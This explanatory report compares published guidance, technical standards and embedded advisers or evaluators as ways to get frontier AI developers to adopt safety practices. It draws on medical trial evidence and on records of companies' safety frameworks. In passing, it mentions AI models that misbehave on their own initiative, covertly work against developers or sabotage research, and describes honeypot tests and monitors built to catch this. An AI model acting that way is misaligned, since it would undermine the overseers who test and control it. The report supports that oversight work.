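# Getting AI developers to adopt safety practices: embedded staff, technical standards and written guidance compared

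## What are the three mechanisms, and when has a developer adopted a safety practice?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many of them publish a safety plan, often called a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A typical plan sets capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. It also describes how the company will test whether a model has reached a threshold, and what protections it will put in place if the model has. Some developers also write risk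 reports, in which they argue that the risk from a given model, or over a given period, is acceptable.

Outsiders who want a developer to write a better plan, or to follow its existing one, can publish guidance, set technical standards or place staff inside the company. Legislators, investors and customers also pressure developers, often through one of these mechanisms.

### The three mechanisms

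Published guidance is public written advice that no one has to follow. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises developers' safety teams on what to put in a report about the models their company uses in-house.

Unlike advice, a technical standard is a specification that several parties have agreed on, and it should be exact enough to check whether a product, process or organisation meets it. An outside body may then certify that a company meets the standard. A recent example in AI is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites AEF-1 as an example of the terms that evaluators and companies should standardise.

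Embedded staff are employed by an outside body but work inside a company for weeks or longer, to advise it or to check it. Their access distinguishes them from other outside reviewers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes assessments in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation, typically in its own offices. Reviewing a company's documents from outside does not count as embedding, even when the same organisation does both. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's report alone when they assessed the company's reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

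The three mechanisms overlap. Delaney and colleagues present their guide as a "harmonized standard", but it is guidance, because a research group wrote it and no developer has to meet it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI applies only to companies that sign it, though the others must still show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) makes a company's own safety plan legally binding on it. One organisation can also use more than one mechanism. METR published an essay on the basic components of safety plans in 2023, began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in 2025 and first placed a staff member inside a developer in 2026.

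### Four roles inside a company

People who work on safety inside a developer can hold four quite different jobs, though all four tend to be called "embedded". In-house safety staff are employees, so the company pays them, sets their tasks and can dismiss them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, explains in its report on third-party assessments that internal teams normally both test for dangerous abilities and assess protections, and that third parties complement their work.

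An on-site adviser works for an outside body and helps the company carry out a practice. The adviser succeeds if the company then carries it out better, even if nobody else hears about it. An embedded evaluator also comes from outside, but judges the company's systems or conduct and reports on them, so the evaluator needs to be independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out evaluators that frontier developers own or govern, that do other significant business with those developers, or whose payment depends on their findings. A company could still get good advice from an adviser who met none of these conditions.

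A government inspector does much the same work as an evaluator but has a legal right to enter. Charnock and colleagues cite American provisions of this kind for nuclear power and banking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named bank supervisors as a precedent when he committed the company to embedded evaluators in September 2026. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The objection is correct, at least on the definition, because a voluntary evaluator enters under an agreement it can lose. Its main sanction is to tell the public.

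One programme can mix these roles. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for what it calls embedded assessments. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, will publish two reports on its findings. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who are to use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's role is closer to an adviser's, although it too will publish some findings. A single person can also move between the roles. If an evaluator finds a gap in a company's monitoring, the engineers will want to know how to fix it, and an evaluator who advises them may have to judge the resulting fix on the next visit.

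### Four stages of adoption

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A company can do one of these without the others. Adopting a safety practice has four stages: writing it down, making it specific enough to check, following it, and reducing risk as a result.

A dated public document is enough to show that a company has written a practice down, but it is weak evidence that the company has done anything more. Delaney and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for the plan a company must write and follow.

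A practice is specific enough to check if two outsiders with the same records would agree on whether the company had followed it. Much of the language in safety plans is not this specific. Charnock and colleagues quote the commitments to outside testing in three plans. Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise it "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". It is hard to see what record could show that a company had broken either commitment. A checkable version would name the tests, the models they apply to, the deadline, the result that triggers action and the person who decides.

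Most of the evidence that a developer follows a safety practice is inside the company: dated test logs, records of who could use a model and from when, minutes of the decision that followed, and what staff remember. A published test result shows that a test took place, but seldom that it took place before the decision it was supposed to inform. Paper compliance means having the document or certificate without doing what it describes. From outside, companies in paper compliance can look just like companies that follow the practice.

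A company may follow a practice faithfully without reducing risk, because its tests may miss the danger. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) stresses that it is still difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. The best evidence of reduced risk would be fewer serious accidents at companies with the practice than at similar companies without it. But there are at most a few dozen developers to compare, and nobody wants to wait for catastrophes, so researchers have to use indirect measures. They can check whether a company's monitors catch attacks planted by testers, or whether a bad test result ever delayed a model. These measures are informative, but a company can do well on them and still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for.

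The stages can happen out of order, which makes it hard to tell what caused a developer to adopt a practice. Engineers may run a test for a year before anyone puts it in a policy. Many recommendations in Delaney and colleagues' guide reflect assessments that Anthropic and other developers had already published. If a developer's conduct matches the guide in 2027, that alone will not show that the guide influenced it.

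### Why a firm may not adopt a practice

A firm may not know how to carry out a safety practice. For example, methods for testing whether a model would sabotage its developer's research are unsettled, and a company new to developing frontier models may have no one who has done this testing.

A developer may know how to build such tests but lack the people or time. The engineers who can build them are also the ones who can improve the model, and a small team facing a launch date has a few days for work that needs weeks.

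A developer may also resist a safety practice because testing delays its product while competitors ship theirs, or because a test can turn up something the company would rather not have on file. Charnock and colleagues list this second worry among the obstacles to giving outside evaluators access, because developers may fear that outsiders will uncover improprieties that cause legal or reputational trouble.

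Finally, a firm may be willing and able to adopt a practice but unable to prove to others that it has done so. Customers and investors then cannot reward the firm for its care, and a rival that would match it cannot tell whether the work is real. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside audits, which could let people invest in frontier AI and use it with more confidence.

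These reasons are hard to tell apart from outside, since a company that does not want to pay will often say it lacks time. One way to find out is to remove the stated obstacle, for example by supplying the tests and the staff to run them. If the company still declines, that obstacle was not the reason.

The table lists hypotheses about which obstacles each mechanism could remove. Embedded staff have two columns, one for advisers and one for evaluators, because their effects are probably nearly opposite.

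| Why the firm does not adopt | Published guidance | Technical standard | On-site adviser | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know how | Helps where the method can be learned from a page | Helps a little; settles what to do more than how | Helps most, including with unwritten know-how | Helps a little, through findings |
| Lacks people or time | Saves some design work | Adds paperwork | Helps while the adviser stays | Takes up staff time |
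| Does not want the cost | Little effect | Helps if buyers, insurers or the law demand it of rivals too | Little effect, beyond making the practice cheaper | Helps if findings reach people with power over the firm |
| Cannot prove it | Little effect | Helps if the certificate is hard to get without the conduct | Little effect | Helps if the evaluator is independent and free to publish |

If this is roughly right, guidance should produce many documents but change what firms do mainly when they hadn't known what to do. Advisers should change firms' practices quickly, though it is less certain that the changes will last after they leave. Standards and evaluators should matter most when a firm is reluctant, but only if someone outside the firm can impose serious consequences for failure.

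### One practice through all three channels

One safety practice is to test a new model for dangerous abilities before the company's own staff use it. Developers usually use their best models internally well before release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement on 7 April. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes privileged tasks that such models perform, including generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. A model with such access could do harm before any pre-release test began, which is why Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) treats tests of the finished model as too late.

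The law addresses only part of the problem. SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes, and to report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer could therefore use a model daily for six weeks between reports.

Guidance would reach the company as a document. Delaney and colleagues give the safety team a template built on two threats, a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an insider who misuses it. For each threat, the team collects evidence about means, motive and opportunity. For a misbehaving model, the team measures what it can do, runs "honeypot" tests that offer it an apparent chance to misbehave unseen, and lists its permissions and the systems that monitor it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), in its report on capability assessments, adds that tests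 should be timely and that someone should be clearly accountable for acting on the results. Reading the guidance takes a few days of staff time. Running the tests is far more expensive, and the company pays for them. The attempt fails if the safety team agrees with the guidance but cannot hold the model back, or if it fills in the template after half the company has started using the model.

To create a standard, developers, evaluators and perhaps large customers would have to agree on a rule. It might bar employees outside the testing team from using a new model until the listed tests are complete and a named executive has signed the result. The company would receive a requirement and, after an audit, a certificate that it could show to customers or a regulator. In return, it would have to attend drafting meetings, pay audit fees and delay every new model. Developers could weaken the rule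 during drafting or exploit its wording later, for example by claiming that a model halfway through training is not "new" or that the company's AI agents are exempt because they are not employees. AEF-1 has already drawn similar criticism from Bak-Coleman (2026), who argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could meet the standard without being independent.

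An on-site adviser would join the testing team for a couple of months, help write the tests and build them into the company's software, so that staff accounts cannot reach a new model until the tests have run. The company gets a working practice and someone trained to maintain it. In return, it must vet the adviser, share secrets and give up some of its engineers' time. The practice is vulnerable after the adviser leaves, when the next model has abilities the tests don't cover and a manager in a hurry asks for an exception.

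An embedded evaluator would compare the test logs with the access records to see which came first, run further tests and report. Embedding evaluators is expensive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working within OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months for one company and a limited set of questions. Charnock and colleagues point out that the company has its own costs too, such as staff to coordinate the visit and measures to protect intellectual property. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

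Embedding an evaluator can also leave the public poorly informed even when the evaluator learns a lot. Companies usually keep the right to remove information from an outsider's report before publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used this right to withhold most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers must then decide how far to trust the evaluator's conclusion without seeing that evidence. An evaluator also needs a written rule to check the company's conduct against. If a company has no written rule on internal use, the evaluator can establish that staff began using a model on a Monday and that testing began that Thursday, but cannot call it a breach.

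## Which of the three works best where they have been tested in trials?

Medical researchers have run hundreds of trials of ways to get doctors and nurses to follow recommended practice. Typically, one group of clinicians receives a leaflet, a visitor or a report on its own performance, while another receives nothing new. The researchers then count how often each group follows the recommended practice. Help in person usually works better than written advice, though a short visit raises that rate by only one or two percentage points more than a leaflet does. Advisers who work with a clinic over months seem to achieve much more, but the evidence is weaker. Even when practice improves, patients often do not become measurably healthier.

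The medical methods match the three mechanisms only roughly. A printed guideline is published guidance, and someone who visits a clinic to help it change acts as an on-site adviser. A clinical auditor resembles an embedded evaluator in comparing conduct with a standard, but usually reports only to the clinician and cannot impose penalties. The closest parallel to a technical standard is the surgical safety checklist, and most of the evidence on it is not from randomised trials. All 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, either compared results before and after a hospital adopted the checklist or followed groups of patients without randomising them.

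### Leaflets, visits and audits

Much of the trial evidence appears in systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* (Giguère, Zomahoun and colleagues, 2020) covers 84 studies, 32 of them randomised trials, of guidelines, journal articles and similar material sent to clinicians. The main outcome was whether clinicians followed the recommended practice, such as prescribing a particular drug. The median effect was 4 percentage points, meaning that clinicians who received the material followed the practice about four more times per 100 occasions that called for it than clinicians who did not. The middle half of the results ran from 1 to 9 points. The material probably made little or no difference to patients' health.

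In an educational outreach visit, a trained person meets clinicians at their workplace, gives them information and sometimes discusses what stops them from changing. Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* (O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues, 2007) covers 69 randomised trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. The main estimate, based on 28 of the trials, was a median gain of 5.6 points, with the middle half of results between 3 and 9. The effect on prescribing was small and fairly predictable, at about 5 points. For other kinds of practice, such as screening, the median was 6 points, but the middle half of results ranged from 3.6 to 16, and the reviewers could not explain the variation. This is the oldest of the Cochrane estimates, from a search that ended in March 2007.

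Audit with feedback has been tested in the most trials. An auditor measures a clinician's performance and tells the clinician how it compares with a standard or with other clinicians. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* (Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues, 2026) includes 292 randomised trials, most of them about prescribing or ordering tests. In the 177 that supplied figures for the main comparison, the median gain was 2.7 points, and the middle half of results ran from zero to 8.6. When the reviewers gave larger studies more weight, the average gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The average is probably higher because a minority of trials found big improvements. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* summarises an earlier version of the review, which had 140 trials and a median gain of 4.3 points, so the typical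 effect has shrunk as trials have accumulated.

The way an auditor gives feedback seems to matter a good deal. In the Cochrane analysis, audits had larger effects when they measured the individual rather than the team, and when they compared that person with top performers rather than the average. Effects were also larger when the feedback came through a local champion the clinician already knew, and when it included a plan for improving. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected. Most of these conclusions come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials may be responsible.

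### Advisers who stay for months

Practice facilitation is closer to what an on-site adviser would do at an AI company. A facilitator works with a whole clinic, usually over several months, auditing its records, helping the staff agree on goals and often adapting the work to the clinic's own problems. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Practice Facilitation Within Primary Care Settings* (Baskerville, Liddy and Hogg, 2012) pooled 23 controlled trials, 20 of them randomised, covering 1,398 practices. Because the trials measured guideline-following in different ways, the reviewers expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. The average effect was 0.56 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.68. If the standard deviations measure variation between clinics, facilitation would lift an average clinic above roughly 70% of clinics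 without a facilitator.

Baskerville and colleagues also report that practices were 2.76 times more likely to adopt guidelines. That number is an odds ratio, which they calculated from the 0.56 with a standard formula, and it makes the effect sound larger than it is. SUPPORT's *Does practice facilitation in primary care settings improve adoption of evidence-based guidelines?* (2016), a summary for health policymakers, converts the result into patient encounters. If patients get the recommended care in 60 of 100 encounters without a facilitator, they would get it in 81 with one. If they start at 20, they would reach 41. Both are gains of 21 percentage points, several times what a leaflet or a visit achieves.

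The true gain is probably smaller than 21 points. Baskerville and colleagues found signs of publication bias, because small trials with small effects were rarer than chance would predict. Every facilitator in their analysis also used audit with feedback, so the gain reflects the whole package, not the adviser's presence alone. Their definition also allowed the facilitator to be a member of the clinic's own staff. Converting the effect into patients may inflate the figure too. If clinics' screening rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, an improvement of 0.56 standard deviations would be about 8 points, which is good but not far above what the other methods achieve.

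Facilitators responsible for fewer clinics tended to get better results. Each additional clinic was associated with an effect about 0.02 standard deviations smaller, so a facilitator with ten more clinics would achieve roughly 0.2 less in each, more than a third of the average effect. More hours of contact were associated with larger effects, and trials that reported adapting the work to the clinic averaged 0.62, against 0.37 for the others. Programme length in months made no detectable difference. An adviser who spends many hours with one organisation over a short period may therefore do better than one who visits occasionally for years.

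### What the effects mean in people

The trials mostly measure how often care follows a recommended practice, so a gain of 4 percentage points could mean that four clinicians in 100 changed completely or that all of them changed slightly. To convert the results into numbers of clinicians, suppose that each one either always follows a practice or never does, and that 60 in 100 already follow it. A gain of 4 points then means that four of the other 40, or 10%, start to follow it. The table applies this calculation to all four methods.

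| Method | Studies | Gain over control, in percentage points | Spread | Of 100 clinicians not following the practice, how many start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | 84, of which 32 randomised | 4 (median) | Middle half of results: 1 to 9 | About 10 |
| Outreach visits | 69, of which 28 in the estimate | 5.6 (median) | Middle half: 3 to 9 | About 14 |
| Audit with feedback | 292, of which 177 in the estimate | 2.7 (median); 6.2 (weighted average) | Middle half: 0 to 8.6 | About 7, or 15 using the average |
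| Practice facilitation | 23 | 21 (converted average) | Margin of error on the average: 17 to 24 | About 50, probably too high |

If only 20 in 100 followed the practice to begin with, all the numbers in the last column would halve. Either way, most clinicians who were not following the practice still do not after a leaflet, a visit or an audit.

### Which comparisons are direct

The table's rows come from separate reviews, whose trials took place in different decades and concerned different practices. A method can look better simply because researchers tried it on clinicians with more room to improve. This matters most when ranking leaflets, visits and audits, because the gaps between them are smaller than the spread of results within each.

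Eight trials in the Cochrane review of visits compared them with another method, usually audit with feedback, and visits came out slightly ahead. SUPPORT's *Do educational outreach visits improve health professional practice and patient outcomes?* (2016) rates the certainty of that finding as low. It also mentions that the "no intervention" groups in the review could include clinicians who had received educational materials. Part of the 5.6-point gain from visits may therefore be a gain over print, and setting the figures for visits and print side by side may understate how much a visitor adds. One of the eight trials is especially relevant to sending advisers into companies. Clinics that had visits and also a prevention coordinator, who organised preventive care on a continuing basis, improved the care of patients at risk of heart disease by 39% more than clinics that had visits alone. This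 is a single trial, but the difference is far larger than any gain from visits alone.

*Effectiveness of strategies to improve health-care provider practices* (Rowe, Rowe and colleagues, 2018) compares the methods more fairly. It analyses 337 studies from low- and middle-income countries together and adjusts for differences such as how well staff performed at the start. Printed information alone improved professionals' practice by a median of 1.4 percentage points. Training or supervision alone typically added 10 to 16 points, and the two together about 18. Group problem solving, in which staff identify problems and try fixes together, added 28 points or more when used alone. That estimate fell to 12 when the researchers included programmes that combined it with other methods. Each study compared a method with a control group rather than with another method, and most of the evidence was of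 low quality. Still, printed information ranks last or nearly last in both rich and poor countries, except when compared with the median effect of audits.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through in three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The team checks who the patient is, what operation is planned and whether the equipment is ready. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks, and the WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least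 500,000 deaths a year.

A drop that large in a study with no control group should have made people cautious, because other changes in those hospitals could have contributed. A much bigger test followed in Ontario, where the province made hospitals report publicly from July 2010 how often they used a surgical checklist. Every hospital in the study had introduced one by that September. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations before adoption with 106,000 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

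The checklist may still have had a modest benefit in Ontario, since the confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That range excludes a halving of deaths like the one in the eight original hospitals. The main comparison covered only three months on each side of adoption, though the researchers got similar results with longer and shorter periods. The study also lacked a control group, but it covered most of the province's surgical hospitals rather than a few that had joined a research project.

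One explanation is that some Ontario hospitals adopted the checklist but did not have the conversations it was meant to prompt. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99% or 100% of operations. Typically, a member of the hospital's own staff, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of Harvard, who wrote the editorial accompanying the study, doubted those numbers. Audits by researchers can find much lower rates. At one neurosurgical centre in Nepal, according to *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, staff had not filled in the form for 38% of emergency operations, and the team had paused before the first cut in only 67%.

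Ninety-seven of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the checklist, which counts against paper compliance as the explanation. Urbach and colleagues observe that, among later studies, only those with team training or a broader safety system of several checklists matched the original results. The quality of the training may have made the difference, or the enthusiasm of hospitals that chose to take part. A simpler explanation is that the early study overstated the effect. Ontario's data cannot be used to tell which of these is right.

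### Coaching in Indian birth centres

*Outcomes of a Coaching-Based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist Program in India* (Semrau and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the BetterBirth trial, which tested a checklist with intensive coaching in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The trial randomly assigned one birth centre in each of 60 pairs to receive the WHO's childbirth checklist and eight months of visits from coaches, while the other carried on as usual. Independent observers watched a sample of births, whereas Ontario relied on hospitals' own counts.

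After two months, birth attendants at the coached centres carried out 73% of the recommended practices, against 42% at the other centres. Four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. The gap had shrunk from 31 points to 18, a loss of over two-fifths, though 18 points is still more than most visits or audits achieve.

The coaching made no measurable difference to the health of mothers or babies, despite a large and carefully observed improvement in attendants' conduct. In a trial of more than 157,000 births, the mother or baby died, or the mother had a severe complication, within a week in 15.1% of births at the coached centres and 15.3% at the others. Perhaps attendants still skipped the practices that matter most, or perhaps the centres lacked the skills and equipment to treat emergencies once staff had spotted them. The centres reached the third of the four stages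 of adoption but not the fourth.

*Enabling Continuous Quality Improvement in Practice* describes a large randomised trial in Vietnam in which trained lay workers acted as facilitators, helping community groups improve care for newborns. After three years, significantly fewer newborns died in the areas with facilitators. The facilitators helped groups make their own improvements, whereas the Indian coaches taught a fixed list. Rowe and colleagues also found strong results for group problem solving. Together, these findings hint that an adviser should help people find what is going wrong in their own workplace before prescribing a remedy. But the Vietnamese and Indian trials cannot settle this, because they also differed in country, staff and length of follow-up.

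### How far this carries over to AI developers

Of these findings, the weak effect of printed guidance probably applies best to AI developers. Most clinicians in the trials had little reason to resist the advice, since following it would not have put them behind a competitor, yet it changed what they did on only a few occasions in 100. A company that would have to delay a product has more reason to ignore a guide. However, a medical leaflet goes to thousands of doctors who each decide alone, while a guide for frontier developers has perhaps a few dozen readers who matter. One persuaded head of safety could change a whole company's written plan. The average doctor's response is little help in predicting how often that happens, but more help in predicting the later stages of adoption, when many busy employees have to change what they do each week.

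The results for visits and facilitation are harder to apply to AI developers, because they mainly concern people who lacked knowledge, time or a system. Baskerville and colleagues found most of their evidence in preventive care, where a clinic can improve a lot by setting up reminders that need not involve the doctor. They did not know whether facilitation would work as well for decisions that doctors must make themselves. By analogy, an on-site adviser could probably help an AI company automate its checks on new models, but nothing in the medical trials suggests that the same adviser could persuade a chief executive to hold back a finished model while a rival releases one. Trials of consultants in manufacturing firms are a better guide to that problem, because those firms compete. Similarly, studies of certification are a better guide to standards that customers demand.

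Commercial secrecy makes one feature of effective clinical audits hard to copy at AI developers. Clinicians respond more when they can see how they compare with the best of their peers, and a health service can supply those figures because it holds everyone's records. AI developers hold their own records and regard much of the detail as commercially sensitive. An evaluator that worked inside several companies could in principle tell each one privately how it compared with the best, without naming anyone. The companies would have to agree to that use of their data, and there are so few of them that a reader might guess which one performed best. Other features are easier to copy. An evaluator could report on the particular team that ran a test late rather than on the whole company, and could deliver the finding through a senior engineer whom that team already trusts.

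Ontario's experience is a reason to be wary of public reporting in which organisations measure their own compliance. If a law made developers publish the share of models they had tested before internal use, most would probably report figures close to 100%, and outsiders would learn little. An evaluator who compared test logs with access records would play the same role as the observers in India.

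Medicine also has an advantage over AI safety because many clinical guidelines rest on earlier research showing that the recommended treatment helps patients. Even so, improvements in clinical practice have often not measurably improved patients' health. AI developers have much less evidence that their tests catch real dangers, so part of the effort to get them to adopt safety practices should go into finding out which practices work.

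A trial of the medical kind would also be very hard to run on AI developers, because they make too few decisions about new models. Suppose developers follow a practice for 60% of new models. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the 5.6-point gain that a typical visit produces, researchers would need about 1,200 decisions in the group with advisers and as many in the group without. Twelve companies that each decided on five models a year would make only 60 decisions a year in total. Detecting even a 21-point gain would take about 70 decisions in each group, and more in practice, because decisions within one company resemble each other.

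Researchers could avoid this problem by counting small acts that happen often, as medical trials count prescriptions. They could record how often staff reviewed a monitoring system's alerts within a day, or how often managers refused requests for access to an untested model. If a developer let them choose at random which of its teams got an adviser first, a few months of such records could show whether the adviser changed what staff did.

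## Has published guidance led AI developers to write safety plans and keep to them?

Without trials of that kind, the evidence on AI developers comes from what they wrote and did after guidance appeared. Written proposals have clearly shaped the content of safety plans. It is less clear whether the proposals led companies to publish plans at all, because governments were pressing developers for public pledges at the same time. Most plans are still too vague for an outsider to check, and the evidence that companies follow them is patchy.

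### From one proposal to twelve plans

METR introduced the idea of a safety plan in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September that year. Like most later plans, it called for stricter safeguards when models reached capability thresholds.

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before the country hosted the first AI Safety Summit. Officials called it a "potential menu" and let each company decide which practices applied. Six of its nine parts covered promises that leading developers had already made to the White House that July. The part closest to a safety plan advised developers to set limits on acceptable risk in advance, commit to safeguards for each level of risk, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. It also advised them to make the limits specific enough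 for outsiders to check.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison of plans, that August, covered three. By December 2025, its comparison covered twelve, all from companies that had signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research group Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that the total was still twelve in early 2026.

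That left eight signatories without a plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers, were not signatories and had not published plans. Laws in California and the European Union now require some developers to have a plan, so any new plans will be weaker evidence about the effect of voluntary guidance.

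### Guidance, pledges and imitation

The British document cannot have prompted Anthropic's plan, because the plan came out five weeks earlier. Officials also compiled the document partly from what companies were already doing. METR's proposal is a more plausible influence, since METR says it came before the first plan.

Companies also copied one another. When it announced a new version of its plan, Anthropic (2026) said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar plans within a few months of the original. Amodei (2026) describes one way this happens in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but Williams and Freund also write that many companies modelled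 their plans on Anthropic's.

The Seoul pledge probably did most to increase the number of plans. METR's idea, Anthropic's example and the British menu had all been public for months before companies signed it, yet METR had only three plans to compare in August 2024. That number quadrupled over the next 16 months. Alibaba and DeepSeek had access to the same guidance but did not sign the pledge, and they published no plans. This comparison is weak because companies chose whether to sign, and those that did may have been planning to publish anyway. The eight signatories without a plan also show that a pledge is not always enough.

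People inside AI companies did not need a guide to persuade them that basic safety practices were a good idea, so neither ignorance nor disagreement seems to have been the main obstacle to adopting them. In spring 2023, before any company had published a safety plan, Schuett and colleagues at GovAI surveyed experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*. They asked 92 people about 50 statements on what leading developers should do, and the 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and have third parties audit their models. Respondents from AI companies were on average more favourable than the others. However, respondents did not have to act on their answers, and an employee's opinion does not commit an employer.

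### What the plans commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve plans on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for a practice the plan did not mention, to 100%, for one it covered in exemplary detail, and deducted marks for vague wording such as "may consider". One researcher scored three of the four areas and another scored the fourth, and two more then reviewed all 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

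The scores are low partly because the plans are measured against industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer. A company that copied the best-scoring passage on each criterion from any of the twelve plans would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area of the plan | Median score | Best single company | Score from copying the best passages |
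|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

The gap between the median score and what a company could score by copying the best passages is widest in governance. Banks have long had internal auditors and risk committees, yet seven of the twelve plans contain nothing on internal audit. A company could learn how to fix this from published sources. In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best passages earn only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet, in which case more guidance would not help until somebody invents them.

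The plans also fall well short of the British advice to set specific limits. All twelve scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could verify, and most companies leave themselves discretion over whether to pause. None promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. METR's comparison of the same plans found that all twelve cover accountability, future revisions and safeguards for released models, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

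Some developers have made their plans vaguer when revising them. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their plans while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, and both weakened some passages without a clear justification. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that could substantially speed up AI development, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The new version replaced the number and dates with "historical rates". It also lets the company justify releasing a model on the ground that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. xAI dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards. Both companies may have kept their internal practices the same, but outsiders now have fewer specific commitments to hold them to.

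Stelling and colleagues did their grading at SaferAI, which had also helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write its plan. G42 came third overall with 24%, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta, and second on governance. Its ranking could reflect advisers improving documents more than public guidance does, or graders favouring work that their own organisation contributed to.

### Whether companies kept their White House promises

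The grading covers only what companies wrote. The most systematic evidence on what they did concerns an earlier set of promises. The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from seven companies in July 2023, from eight more companies that September and from Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

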